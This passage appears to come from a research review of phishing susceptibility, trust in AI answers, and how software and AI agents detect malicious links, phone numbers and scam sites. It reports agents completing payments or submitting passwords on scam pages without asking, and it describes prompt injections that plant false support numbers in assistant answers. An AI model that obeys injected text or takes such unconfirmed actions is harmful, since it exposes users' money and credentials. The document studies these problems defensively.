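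Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, rated nine simulated phishing emails for authority and urgency. The emails had gone to 62,000 employees over six weeks, and those with authority cues drew more clicks. With so many recipients, each email's click rate is precise, but the comparison rests on only nine emails. Their stories also differed, so the effect of one unusually believable story could be mistaken for an effect of authority.

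Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) found the opposite for authority in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*. They sent 2,624 students emails that used different influence techniques. Authority made the students less likely to comply, after the researchers accounted for the other techniques and the students' gender. An email that stressed scarcity and asked for quick action fooled 9.1 percent, slightly fewer than the 10.3 percent who fell for a friendly, humorous one. Perhaps employees have more reason to obey a manager than students do to obey an official they have never heard of.

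A third experiment found no meaningful relationship between urgency or authority and unsafe actions, such as clicking a link or submitting personal information. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent more than 13,000 test emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies during 2024. About 5 percent of the emails led to an unsafe action. Appeals to helpfulness had the strongest relationship with these actions, followed by emails that seemed to come from inside the company and emails that included personal details.

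The strongest correlation, for helpfulness, was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so helpfulness accounts for about half a percent of the variation in what people did. Tóth and colleagues suggest that employees have seen so many urgent messages that urgency no longer works on them. This is plausible for a workforce that gets regular security training, but each email combined several cues, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of urgency.

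A questionnaire study, *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), found a much larger effect. Its 164 respondents had an average susceptibility score of 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without. Warnings about risk seemed to make people more careful. However, people answering a questionnaire have nothing to lose and may behave differently with their own inbox.

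Readers' comments in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails written by language models, help explain the mixed results. Of the clearly positive or negative comments on urgency and pressure, 52.4 percent were positive and the rest negative. One reader took a 48-hour deadline seriously because missing it would supposedly cause delays. Another asked, "why the pressure?" A deadline can seem routine or suspicious, depending on whether the reader can think of an honest reason for it.

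Urgency therefore seems to help a scam when the reader already finds the request plausible, do little when people see urgent messages every day, and arouse suspicion when the deadline has no obvious reason. This is an interpretation of studies with different designs, and no single experiment has established it. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) found that 45 of 82 studies reported too little data to calculate an effect size, so a more precise estimate would be difficult.

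Criminals don't always need urgency. In Lu and Butler's collection of scam messages from Reddit, the fastest-growing type was the romance scam, in which the scammer talks to the victim for a long time before asking for money. Reports of romance scams grew by 168 percent a year.

People can also be under pressure that the scammer didn't create. In *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025), the information systems professor Milena Head describes research in which people became significantly worse at spotting suspicious messages while busy with demanding tasks. A traveller who has missed a connection and is looking after two tired children may be in a similar state.

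### A story that fits the reader's situation

The story in a phishing email seems to matter more than the pressure. When Sommestad and Karlzén compared different stories sent to similar people, the more successful story worked 5.9 times as often as the other. This figure is somewhat inflated, because they chose which email to call the better one after seeing the results, so the ratio could never fall below one. But chance is unlikely to explain differences as large as these:

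| People tested | A story that mostly failed | A story that often worked |
|---|---|---|
| University students | A credit card scam: 0.3% | A problem with course registration: 37% |
| Employees of 20 European companies | A warning that their data was on the dark web: 0% | A notice that someone had mentioned them in Jira, a project-tracking tool: 36% |
| Staff at UC San Diego Health | A request to update an Outlook password: 1.8% | A change to the holiday policy: 30.8% |

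The student figures come from an experiment in Sommestad and Karlzén's review, the company figures from Tóth and colleagues, and the hospital figures from a large study of phishing training by Ho and colleagues. Tóth and colleagues sent the Jira and dark web emails to fewer than 100 people each, so those two percentages are imprecise. Still, the successful stories were about things the recipients were probably already dealing with, such as course registration or holidays, whereas few people expect a stranger to contact them about the dark web.

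The course registration email also shows that a threat can work if it fits the recipient's situation. Students who were about to choose their courses had a real reason to worry about losing a place.

NIST has a term for this fit, premise alignment. It is one half of the Phish Scale, a method that NIST researchers published in 2020 for rating how hard a phishing email is to recognise. The other half is the number of visible clues, such as spelling mistakes or an odd sender address. To rate premise alignment, an organisation considers five things:

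- whether the email imitates a familiar process at work
- whether it is relevant to the recipient's job
- whether it matches other events, including events outside work
- whether ignoring it seems to have consequences
- whether recipients have had training or warnings about this kind of message

The first four raise the score and the fifth lowers it. Urgency comes under the fourth, so on this scale it is only one of several things that can make an email convincing.

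Sommestad and Karlzén describe an experiment in which every recipient got the same fake voicemail notice by email. Recipients who had missed a call, and so were expecting such a notice, found it more believable than those who knew they hadn't. The first group focused on the convincing parts of the message and paid less attention to the clues that it was false.

Email scammers usually have to guess what each recipient is waiting for. Timing can make a large difference. In tests by the security company Cofense, an email about an online order fooled 4.4 percent of recipients in one quarter of 2018 and 18.4 percent in the next. In another experiment, researchers emailed military cadets about their grades at the end of a semester and concluded that the timing had been essential.

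A scammer who plants a false support number doesn't have to guess what premise will fit the victim. Alex Rivlin was already looking for Royal Caribbean's number when he got a false one, so he needed no urgency cue to make him call.

The false warnings that researchers got Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT to issue are more like ordinary phishing emails. Tóth and colleagues tested three similar stories. A notice about unusual sign-in activity fooled 2.9 percent of recipients, a password email fooled 6.2 percent, and the dark web warning fooled nobody. The invented example earlier in this report falls within this range, with 3 percent of people assumed to act on an unsolicited warning. An assistant might make the warning more convincing than an email, but these results give no reason to expect that most readers would call.

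The same example assumed that 30 percent of people who asked for a refund number and got a false one would call it. None of these experiments measured this rate directly, because the participants hadn't asked for the emails. Nearly a third of hospital staff clicked on an unrequested email about holidays, so 30 percent may be too low for people who are looking for a number.

Knowing how an organisation normally behaves can help a person recognise a scam. At the companies in Tóth and colleagues' study, new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce in hiring periods but about a quarter of those who fell for the emails. They may have had less training, but they also knew less about what the company's normal messages looked like. Similarly, most of an airline's customers have never called its refund desk and can't tell whether a request for a card number is normal.

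### What happened when researchers made the calls

Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, tested phone scams on university staff who didn't know about the study. In March 2017, they called 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University using automatic dialling software. They randomly divided the numbers into ten groups of 300 and varied the story, the voice and the displayed phone number.

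Everyone who answered heard a recorded message that asked them to press 1 to continue. A second message asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which American companies often use to confirm a person's identity. The software recorded whether a person pressed any digits, but not which ones. It then explained the study and asked whether the call had been convincing.

In total, 148 people entered something. After excluding those who then said they hadn't believed the call, Tu and colleagues counted 111 people, or 3.7 percent, as possibly tricked. The true number could be higher or lower. Some people admitted to entering false digits, and others might have refused to give their full Social Security number to a real scammer. Most of the calls went to voicemail, so the rate among people who answered must have been higher.

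The calls used four stories. In two, the caller claimed to be from the IRS, the American tax authority, and mentioned either a lawsuit or an unclaimed refund. In the other two, the caller claimed to be from a university payroll office that the researchers had made up, and said the employee either was due a bonus or had to update their tax details to be paid. In all four, the caller began by describing the message as an urgent, final notice.

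| Comparison | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|
| Tax authority, both stories | 3 of 600 |
| Employer, both stories | 39 of 600 |
| Threatening stories, from either organisation | 23 of 600 |
| Rewarding stories, from either organisation | 19 of 600 |

Thirteen times as many people fell for the employer calls as for the tax calls, although both were equally urgent. Part of the gap may come from the phone numbers, because the tax calls in this comparison showed a Washington number and the employer calls showed a local one. But the story also made a considerable difference. When both kinds of call showed a local number, 21 of 300 people fell for the payroll call and 6 of 300 fell for the matching tax call.

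The prospect of a bonus worked about as well as a threat, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Fear is therefore not essential, at least in a short recorded message.

People's explanations fit the idea of premise alignment. Those who rejected the tax calls mostly said that the IRS wouldn't phone like that or that they had already heard of the scam, which had been widely covered in the news. Those who believed the employer calls mentioned wanting their pay or bonus. Two people rejected the employer call because it asked for only part of their Social Security number, and they thought a real payroll office would have asked for all of it.

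The tax call also tricked more people when it came from a toll-free number (12 out of 300) than when it came from a Washington number (2 out of 300). Toll-free numbers may seem official because many businesses use them for customer service. The false Gemini warning used one too.

The number of people tricked by the payroll call rose from 21 to 31 out of 300 when a false caller ID displayed an official-sounding office name. By the researchers' own calculation, a difference of that size could easily occur by chance, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the false caller ID had a significant effect.

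In the experiment, 112 people called back after missing a call. This was the part of the experiment most like a scam through an AI assistant, but it received little attention. People called back 47 times out of 600 for the two employer stories and 10 times out of 600 for the matching tax stories. Some had presumably listened to a voicemail, while others may only have seen an unfamiliar number and wondered who it was. Tu and colleagues don't report how many of these callers entered any digits, so the results can't show whether people who make the call themselves are easier to deceive.

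### Whether training helps

Many employers regularly send test phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Sommestad and Karlzén found that people with training fell for phishing 0.4 times as often as those without it, but the likely range was 0.1 to 1.3, so the training could have prevented 90% of mistakes or increased them by 30%. In one study they reviewed, many employees clicked on a phishing link after the head of security had told them to ignore it, possibly out of curiosity.

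In a much larger experiment at UC San Diego Health, published in 2025, Ho and colleagues sent ten test emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to receive either one of several kinds of training after clicking or no training, so differences between the groups should reflect the training rather than who received it.

Trained employees had a failure rate on the test emails only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's mandatory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. By the end of the experiment, more than half of the staff had clicked on at least one test email.

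Defenders of training can object that most of the hospital's staff did hardly any. Three-quarters spent a minute or less on the lesson, and about a third closed it immediately. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they chose to finish it and may already have been more careful. A longer or compulsory lesson might work better.

Tóth and colleagues required anyone who fell for a test email to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of successful test emails fell from 8.5 percent in January to around 4.2 percent at the end of the year, and the researchers credit the training. But they had no untrained group for comparison, and both the emails and the staff changed during the year. If the January emails were more convincing than the later ones, the rate would have fallen without any training.

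The study's other main result is weaker than it looks. About 70 percent of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, which Tóth and colleagues present as evidence that the feedback worked. But only about 5 percent of the emails succeeded, so most people would avoid a second mistake even without feedback. Someone with a 5 percent chance of falling for each of five remaining emails has a 77 percent chance of avoiding them all.

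Hydari and colleagues found that a click followed by a lesson might even make the next click more likely. They followed 19,341 university employees through 17 tests between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test email went on to click on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who hadn't. Most of this gap arose because some people click more than others in general. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that a click and the lesson after it raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

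They suggest that employees learn from a harmless test that clicking has no consequences. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explained clearly how to report an email largely removed the effect. However, the clicks were not randomly assigned, so a person's workload could have affected both the first click and the second. Ho and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence on the main question, and it found that ordinary training does very little.

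Even good phishing training may not help people spot a scam in an AI answer. Employees learn to check the sender's address, look for spelling mistakes and be suspicious of deadlines. A false airline number in a ChatGPT answer has no sender address and probably no spelling mistakes or deadline. The usual advice to check an organisation's number independently can also fail if the person checks with an assistant, as happened to the man who asked Meta's chatbot about a Facebook help line.

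Specific warnings may be more useful than general ones. The university staff who rejected the tax calls often knew about that specific scam, and the Phish Scale lowers an email's score when people have heard about similar messages. A bank could tell its customers that assistants sometimes give out false support numbers and that the right one is on the back of their card. This advice is short, and customers can follow it without judging whether an answer looks suspicious, but none of these experiments tested it.

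### What an AI answer changes

The apparent sender of a message can greatly affect whether people fall for it. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, 72 percent of students fell for an email that seemed to come from a friend, compared with 16 percent when it seemed to come from a stranger. But people don't necessarily check technical details. In another study, it made no difference whether an email came from the right mail server.

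A scam message in an assistant's answer appears to come from the assistant, which Permiso thought made its test messages more convincing. The size of that effect would depend on how much people trust the assistant, and the evidence on that is more mixed than security companies' warnings suggest.

In an experiment published in 2025, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral of MIT showed AI and traditional search results to a large sample representative of the US population. On average, people trusted the AI results less. Adding links and citations raised trust in the AI results, even when the links were wrong or invented. A false phone number with a citation might therefore seem more reliable than the same number alone. The researchers measured self-reported trust and didn't ask participants to call anyone or hand over money.

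People may also rely on an answer without having much confidence in AI in general. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research assigned people to research and compare products with either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on a language model. The AI group finished faster and used fewer searches. When the tool was right, both groups made similarly accurate decisions, but when it was wrong, many people in the AI group accepted the mistake.

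Of these experiments, this one is probably the most similar to a person getting a false phone number in an AI answer. The participants had asked the question themselves, and the correct information was available to anyone who kept looking. The search group was more likely to find it because they had to visit several pages. But finding a phone number takes less work than comparing products, so someone who wants only a number may look at even fewer pages.

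The words around a wrong answer can make it more persuasive. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions using answers from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it added an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Google's AI Overviews gave false Emirates phone numbers along with step-by-step booking instructions, which could have made people rely on the numbers more, as the explanations did in the study.

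Li and Aral found that citations increased trust even when the citations were wrong, but Kim and colleagues found that sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Sources can help people who open them and reassure those who don't, which would explain both results. If so, a citation's effect depends largely on how often people click on it.

The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with their consent, to see how often they clicked on links in Google search results. People clicked on a link in the AI summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary.

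The summaries may not be why people clicked less, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than for others, and a person who asks when a battle took place may need nothing further. But the 1 percent figure shows that a link under an answer is a weak safeguard if people have to open it. Even opening the link might not help with a planted number, because the cited page contains the same false number.

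People who get a single answer also have nothing to compare it with. In the search experiment, participants who used a search engine made fewer mistakes. They had more opportunities to find conflicting information, but Spatharioti and colleagues didn't test whether that was the reason.

### The claim that 92 percent never check

Globes begins its report on false support numbers by stating that "92% of users accept AI-generated answers as established fact" and don't verify them. It attributes this to unnamed "studies", so readers can't tell from the article who took part, what the researchers asked or whether anyone observed people's behaviour. The 92% figure shouldn't be used to estimate how many people would call a scammer.

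The Pew figures also don't support the claim that nearly everyone accepts AI answers as fact. A person who ignores the links in a summary may check the answer elsewhere, already know it or decide not to believe it. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted AI search results less than traditional ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

A small change in wording can also produce a number like this. Suppose 8 percent of people in a survey say they always check an assistant's answers. The other 92 percent would include people who check most of the time, or only when money is involved. A headline could correctly say that 92 percent "don't always check", but changing that to "never check" would make it false.

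Dan Lasker, one of the researchers behind the study that Globes reported, thinks people have learned to be wary of links in emails and text messages but not of phone numbers that an AI system presents as fact. This fits the evidence on premise alignment, since people looking for a number have little reason to suspect the one they get. His claim about users is still an opinion, because he studied the scammers' web pages.

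### What nobody in these experiments measured

None of the experiments described here put a scammer's phone number or link in an AI answer and counted how many people used it. The email studies measured clicks on unsolicited messages, Tu and colleagues measured responses to unexpected calls, and the experiments on AI answers used questions about facts and products. Each covers part of the problem, but combining their percentages wouldn't reliably estimate how many people would call a false refund line.

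Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the source of a wrong number affects how many people call it. They could invent a company, give participants a reason to contact it and supply a wrong number that leads to a recording explaining the study. One group might get the number from an assistant and the other from a page of search results that also lists the company's website. If 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other called the wrong number, about 350 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

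An unsolicited warning would need a larger experiment because fewer people respond. Detecting a rise from 3 percent for an email to 6 percent for the same warning in an assistant's summary would take roughly 750 people per group. Participants would also have to believe their own account was at risk, which is harder to justify ethically than inventing a company. Tu and colleagues used a harmless recorded call, but some employees still complained, and the university's ethics board paused the experiment for about 12 hours to review it before allowing the calls to continue.

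## How well software recognises a malicious link or number

If few people check a contact detail before they use it, software could check it for them. A program can collect a lot of information about a link in under a minute, but very little about a phone number. All the tests described here used links, websites or messages, and none measured how well software recognises a scammer's phone number.

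### What a link reveals

The most useful part of a web address is the registered domain, the name that someone has bought and controls. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, gives the example of acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud. It looks like a company's page on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the registered domain is com-docs.cloud, and whoever owns that domain can put any words in front of it. Software can extract the registered domain reliably, but it also needs a record of which domain the real company uses.

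Other clues are weaker. Scammers often use new domains, but so do new businesses. A link shortener hides the destination until software follows the redirect. Lu and Butler found shorteners in every category of scam they studied, but honest companies use them too. A valid security certificate shows that the connection is encrypted, not that the site's owner is honest.

Page content can show whether a link is malicious, but software may have to use the site to see that content. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that clicks through a website, fills in forms with made-up details and searches the web for the company behind it. One site offered a free backpack in the name of an American sports retailer and had a valid certificate. The system found that the countdown restarted after it ran out, that the names of the "winners" led nowhere, and that the free prize required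 a credit card.

Kaur and colleagues compared several detectors on 1,551 scam sites and 1,500 genuine ones:

| What the software examined | Scam sites caught | Share of its warnings that were right | Median time per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address only (URLNet) | 19% | 35% | 1.2 seconds |
| A fixed list of features of the page, domain and social media accounts (BeyondPhish) | 70% | 87% | 53.7 seconds |
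| The whole site, by investigating it (ReDence) | 98% | 97% | 43.8 seconds |

URLNet did worse than random guessing. It is only one design, but the result suggests that the address of a fake shop or lender often contains little for software to detect. ReDence is accurate but takes 44 seconds, which is a long wait for someone who asked a chatbot for a link.

### How much the blocklists miss

Blocklists are faster because they only look up whether somebody has already identified an address as malicious. In October 2026, Kaur and colleagues ran ReDence on newly registered websites and found 4,042 scams. They immediately checked each one against Google Safe Browsing, Microsoft SmartScreen, Malwarebytes Browser Guard and Norton Safe Web. Each product flagged 15 to 20 percent of the scams, and all four together flagged 27.5 percent.

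The products did much better on sites that steal passwords. At least one of them flagged 61 percent of these, compared with 17 percent of the other scams, such as fake shops and investment schemes. For fake technical support sites, coverage ranged from 27 to 39 percent. A week later, each product flagged between 31 and 46 percent of all the sites. However, the researchers had reported every site themselves, and coverage might have grown more slowly without those reports.

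VirusTotal had analysed only 8,944 of the links in Lu and Butler's collection. Of these, 64 percent had never been flagged by any of its security products, and the products often disagreed about the rest. Not all of the links were dangerous, so 64 percent isn't a true miss rate. *PhishLumos* (2025) reports a higher share of flagged links. Its system uncovered 77,391 new addresses connected with phishing campaigns, and 80.5 percent of them were later flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's 90 products.

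Later detection may come too late for a person who clicks on the first day. Counting a link as detected when only one of 90 products flags it is also a lenient test. An assistant that blocked every link with a single flag would catch more scams, but it would also block every link that any product had flagged by mistake.

Blocklists also add the same site at different times. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared several lists with the one kept by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. PhishTank and OpenPhish typically listed a domain about four days after the association did. A list called Phishing.Database took a median of 64 days, which is longer than many phishing pages stay online.

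### What a phone number reveals

Software can look up a phone number's country, its type (such as landline, mobile or internet telephony) and any complaints about it, but none of these shows who will answer.

Six of the ten largest scam campaigns that Cisco Talos tracked relied on internet phone numbers, according to TechNadu's *VoIP Providers, Preferred by Attackers for High-Volume, Cheaper Email Scams*. But many honest businesses also use internet telephony, so a filter that rejected these numbers would block many real support lines. A number's country is no better for identifying scams. About 81 percent of the 16,745 numbers in Lu and Butler's scam messages had codes from the numbering plan that covers the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, but scammers can rent or fake such numbers from anywhere. Lu and Butler didn't try to identify the numbers' owners because doing so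 at scale is difficult and prone to error.

Complaint records work best for numbers that stay in use, though a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a number is safe. Cisco Talos found that email scammers often rotate their numbers, so a complaint may arrive after the scammer has stopped using the number. Numbers planted on web pages may stay in use much longer, giving victims time to report them. Graphika traced one such number back to 2016.

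The best test is whether the number appears on the organisation's own website. A false airline number fails this test even before anyone has complained. Some genuine numbers also fail, because companies publish them only in their apps, on tickets or on the backs of cards. A mismatch is a reason not to vouch for a number, but it doesn't prove fraud. ReDence investigates websites further, but software can't do the same with a phone number without ringing it.

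### Whether a language model notices a disguised link

An assistant's own model could also judge a link by reading it. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61,845 disguised links, ten everyday scenarios (including parcel tracking and customer service) and 12 models. The researchers took real malicious domains from public lists and changed the parts of the address that a domain's owner controls: the subdomain in front of the domain, the path after it and the parameters after a question mark. They told each model to watch for attacks, then gave it a short message recommending the link and had it decide whether to accept the link.

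Of the 12 models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the fewest malicious links, at 32.9 percent, and Mixtral 8x7B the most, at 99.9 percent. GPT-4o accepted about 38 percent and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 90 percent. All 12 models are old by the standards of late 2026.

These rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary malicious links. When a set of disguises fooled a model less than 10 percent of the time in a scenario, the researchers had another model rewrite them to work better. Before the rewriting, the disguises fooled GPT-3.5 Turbo about 14 percent of the time on average. The message around the link also vouched for it, for instance by calling it the "official tracking page" for a parcel.

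Malicious links containing a recommendation, such as "this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service", succeeded 71.5 percent of the time. Those containing a famous domain name succeeded less often, at 60.9 percent, perhaps because the models knew what the real address looked like. The paper reports how the length of each part of the address affected success, but doesn't give a separate success rate for each part. Subdomains of up to 20 characters fooled the models more often than longer ones, while the length of the path or parameters made no difference. The paper contradicts itself on domain endings. It reports that familiar ones such as .com fooled the models less often, then suggests that attackers use them to succeed more often.

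Kong and colleagues also built a filter called URLGuard by training a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 280 labelled links, half of them malicious. In nine scenarios that it hadn't seen in training, it accepted about 17 percent of the malicious links, compared with 98 percent for the same model without this training. It still accepted 61 percent in the music scenario and 70 percent in the weather scenario. The larger problem is that the researchers report no false alarm rate, so a filter that rejected every link, safe or malicious, would have scored better on this test.

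### Whether a language model recognises a scam message

Lu and Butler measured false alarms as well as missed scams. They gave four language models 175,430 scam conversations and a large public collection of ordinary chat, and asked whether each text looked like a scam. Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9 percent of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the ordinary texts. GPT-5 missed 18.8 percent of the scams. Mistral Fraud, which its developer had trained to detect fraud, wrongly flagged 60.2 percent of the ordinary texts.

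GPT-5's service refused to judge nearly 4 percent of the scams because they contained profanity or other "inappropriate content", so a scammer might avoid detection by swearing. The models were much better at recognising repetitive scams, such as fake parcel and road toll notices, than conversations that begin with a message supposedly sent to the wrong number.

The real false alarm rate may be higher than 0.5 percent, because the ordinary texts were casual conversations, which are easier to tell apart from scams than real bank alerts or delivery notices. This kind of detector would also struggle to catch a planted support number in an assistant's answer, because a sentence like "You can reach the airline on this number" reads the same whether the number is real or false.

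### Agents that open the link themselves

Some assistants work as agents, which can open links, fill in forms and make payments for the user. In 2025, the security company Guardio tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and described the results in *Scamlexity*. Guardio built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked it to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet added the watch to the cart, filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout.

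Guardio also sent an email from a new ProtonMail address that claimed to come from a Wells Fargo investment manager. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet opened the page and encouraged the user to log in. Google Safe Browsing was active in the browser and flagged neither site. Guardio sells scam protection and doesn't report how many runs failed, so the tests show that these errors were possible in 2025 but not how common they were.

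In February 2026, Meller published results for eight models on 30 simulated office tasks, such as sorting an inbox that contained a phishing link. Their safety scores ranged from 35 to 92 percent. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, opened a fake SharePoint page, submitted the user's password and only then pointed out that the domain was false.

Meller then gave the models about 1,200 words of general security advice, including a rule to read the domain before opening a link. Critical failures across all runs fell from 287 to 10. Meller doesn't report whether the advice also made the models refuse genuine requests.

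*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in seven models. When a user asked an agent to log in at a phishing link, it gave away account information in 20 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model. Agents that were only sorting an inbox gave it away less often but left more genuine tasks undone. Between the two tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31 to 2 percent, while the share of genuine logins it failed to attempt rose from 7 to 88 percent.

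One of the eight warning signs in the test was an unencrypted connection to the correct address, which most people wouldn't call phishing. Opus 4.8 missed this sign 91 percent of the time when asked to log in. Without those cases, its leak rate would have been about 23 percent instead of 31.

The companies in the test were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned their domains in training. Supplying the official domain and telling the agent to compare it with the link reduced leaks and increased completed tasks for five of the seven models. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 72 to 22 percent. Comparing a link with a known domain is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar address looks suspicious, and for real companies the correct domain is usually available.

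*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 on working copies of 363 reported scam sites. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna completed the harmful step, usually a payment, in 11 percent of cases, and those running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 35 percent. Across the six models, agents went ahead in 28 percent of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2 percent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

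Most of these failures happened even though the model could recognise the scam. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models identified 97 percent of the scam sites, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them. In 45 percent of cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private individual for a rental, then paid it. Agents that proceeded despite a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason, as though a request to book a flat included agreement to any terms the website added.

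Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the request for three of the models, warning that some websites may be scams. Deception fell by 24 percentage points, while completed tasks on genuine sites fell by only 3. A developer could easily add such a sentence. However, every scam site in the test showed a sign of the fraud before payment, and in about half the cases the researchers had added that sign themselves. Fake shops outside the test may show no such sign, so the models could do worse on them.

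### Why most warnings could be wrong

A detector that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 1 contact detail in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95 percent of the malicious ones but also flags 2 percent of the genuine ones. Out of 100,000 contact details, the result would be:

| | Malicious | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details checked | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
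| Warnings | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 warnings, or about 4.5 percent, are correct. The detector rarely flags a genuine link or number, but it checks so many genuine ones that its false warnings outnumber the scams.

A person who received ten contact details a week from an assistant would see about ten false warnings a year and one correct warning every two years, so they would have good reason to ignore the correct one when it appeared.

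If the detector caught all 100 scams, the share of correct warnings would rise only to 4.8 percent. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would instead raise it to about half. Even at Llama 3.3's false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, about five in six warnings would be wrong.

Few of these tests are large enough to measure false alarms this precisely. Two of the models in ScamWorld wrongly flagged none of the 53 genuine sites when asked directly, but with so few sites, their actual false alarm rates could still be as high as about 5 percent.

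The false-alarm rate also depends on which genuine sites the software checks. ReDence wrongly flagged 47 of the 1,500 genuine sites in its test set, or about 3 percent. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged roughly 17,000 of the 552,809 sites it checked in October, but it flagged only 4,054 in total, and Kaur and colleagues found just 12 false alarms among them. The genuine sites in the test were probably harder to tell from scams, because the researchers had chosen ones in the same lines of business, such as lending. The reviewers of the October results also knew that ReDence had flagged the sites, which may have made them quicker to agree.

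An assistant could give fewer warnings by investigating the quick detector's alarms before alerting the user. If ReDence checked the 2,093 flagged details and performed as it did on its test set, about 93 correct warnings and 63 false ones would remain, so about 60 percent would be correct. This assumes that all the details are links and that the two systems make unrelated mistakes, but both might flag a genuine lender with a week-old website.

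Another option is to concentrate on questions that more often lead to scams. In Netcraft's test of login questions, 0.28 percent of the links were malicious. At that rate, only about 12 percent of the invented detector's warnings would be right, though that is nearly three times the earlier share.

A warning also has to give the user something to act on. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, experienced reviewers examined 60 scam sites for up to two minutes each and recognised only 37 as scams. Ordinary users would probably do no better if an assistant told them only to be careful. A warning such as "This link goes to com-docs.cloud, not to your company's SharePoint" gives them a fact they can check, though none of these studies tested whether people heed such a warning more often.

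## Technical controls on what an assistant reads and displays

Software can keep a false phone number out of an answer without deciding whether the number is malicious. For example, it can delete hidden text from an email before the model reads it, or block a number that appears only in a stranger's message. Developers can apply such controls to the model's input, training, and output. Most existing controls target hidden instructions or data theft, and few address a false number on an ordinary web page.

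### Before the model reads the text

Email systems can screen incoming messages for prompt injections. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced a filter that does this in Defender for Office 365, its email security product. The filter classifies messages containing prompt injections as phishing and quarantines the clearest cases before an assistant can process them. It is on by default, but only for organisations with a Defender Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licence.

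Microsoft lists three aims of the attacks: stealing information, discovering an assistant's tools and exposing its standing instructions. A false security warning has none of these aims, but the filter might still catch it because the attacker also has to write a command to the assistant. Microsoft's notice doesn't include a detection rate or false alarm rate.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) mentions a blunter control, which stops Copilot from using external email in its answers. This would block a stranger's hidden text however it was worded. But employees who deal mainly with customers would lose summaries of the messages they most need to read, and Copilot could still use an email sent from a colleague's hacked account.

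A less drastic measure is to remove invisible text. Figueroa recommends deleting text that is white or has a font size of zero before the email reaches the model, which would also delete the attacker's phone number. This does little harm to summaries, which rarely need words that the reader can't see. But attackers can hide text in many other ways, including with the invisible characters that Google declined to filter out in 2025. They can also leave the instruction visible at the bottom of a long newsletter, where few people will read it.

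Classifiers look for malicious instructions in both visible and hidden text. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes machine-learning models that check the emails and files Gemini is about to use. Gemini leaves out any material that contains malicious instructions and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if nothing is left. The user sees a security notice with a link to more information. Google warns on its help page that one malicious message may stop Gemini from summarising a group of emails, so a false alarm could leave the user without any summary.

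Injection detectors can sharply reduce the share of tasks that an agent completes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested one that stopped an agent running GPT-4o whenever the detector flagged something. It reduced the attackers' success rate to 8 percent, but the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 50 to 21 percent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar fall, from 61 to 32 percent, with the same benchmark and a different attack. Newer detectors may do better. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for them, counts both the harmless text they flag and the attacks they miss.

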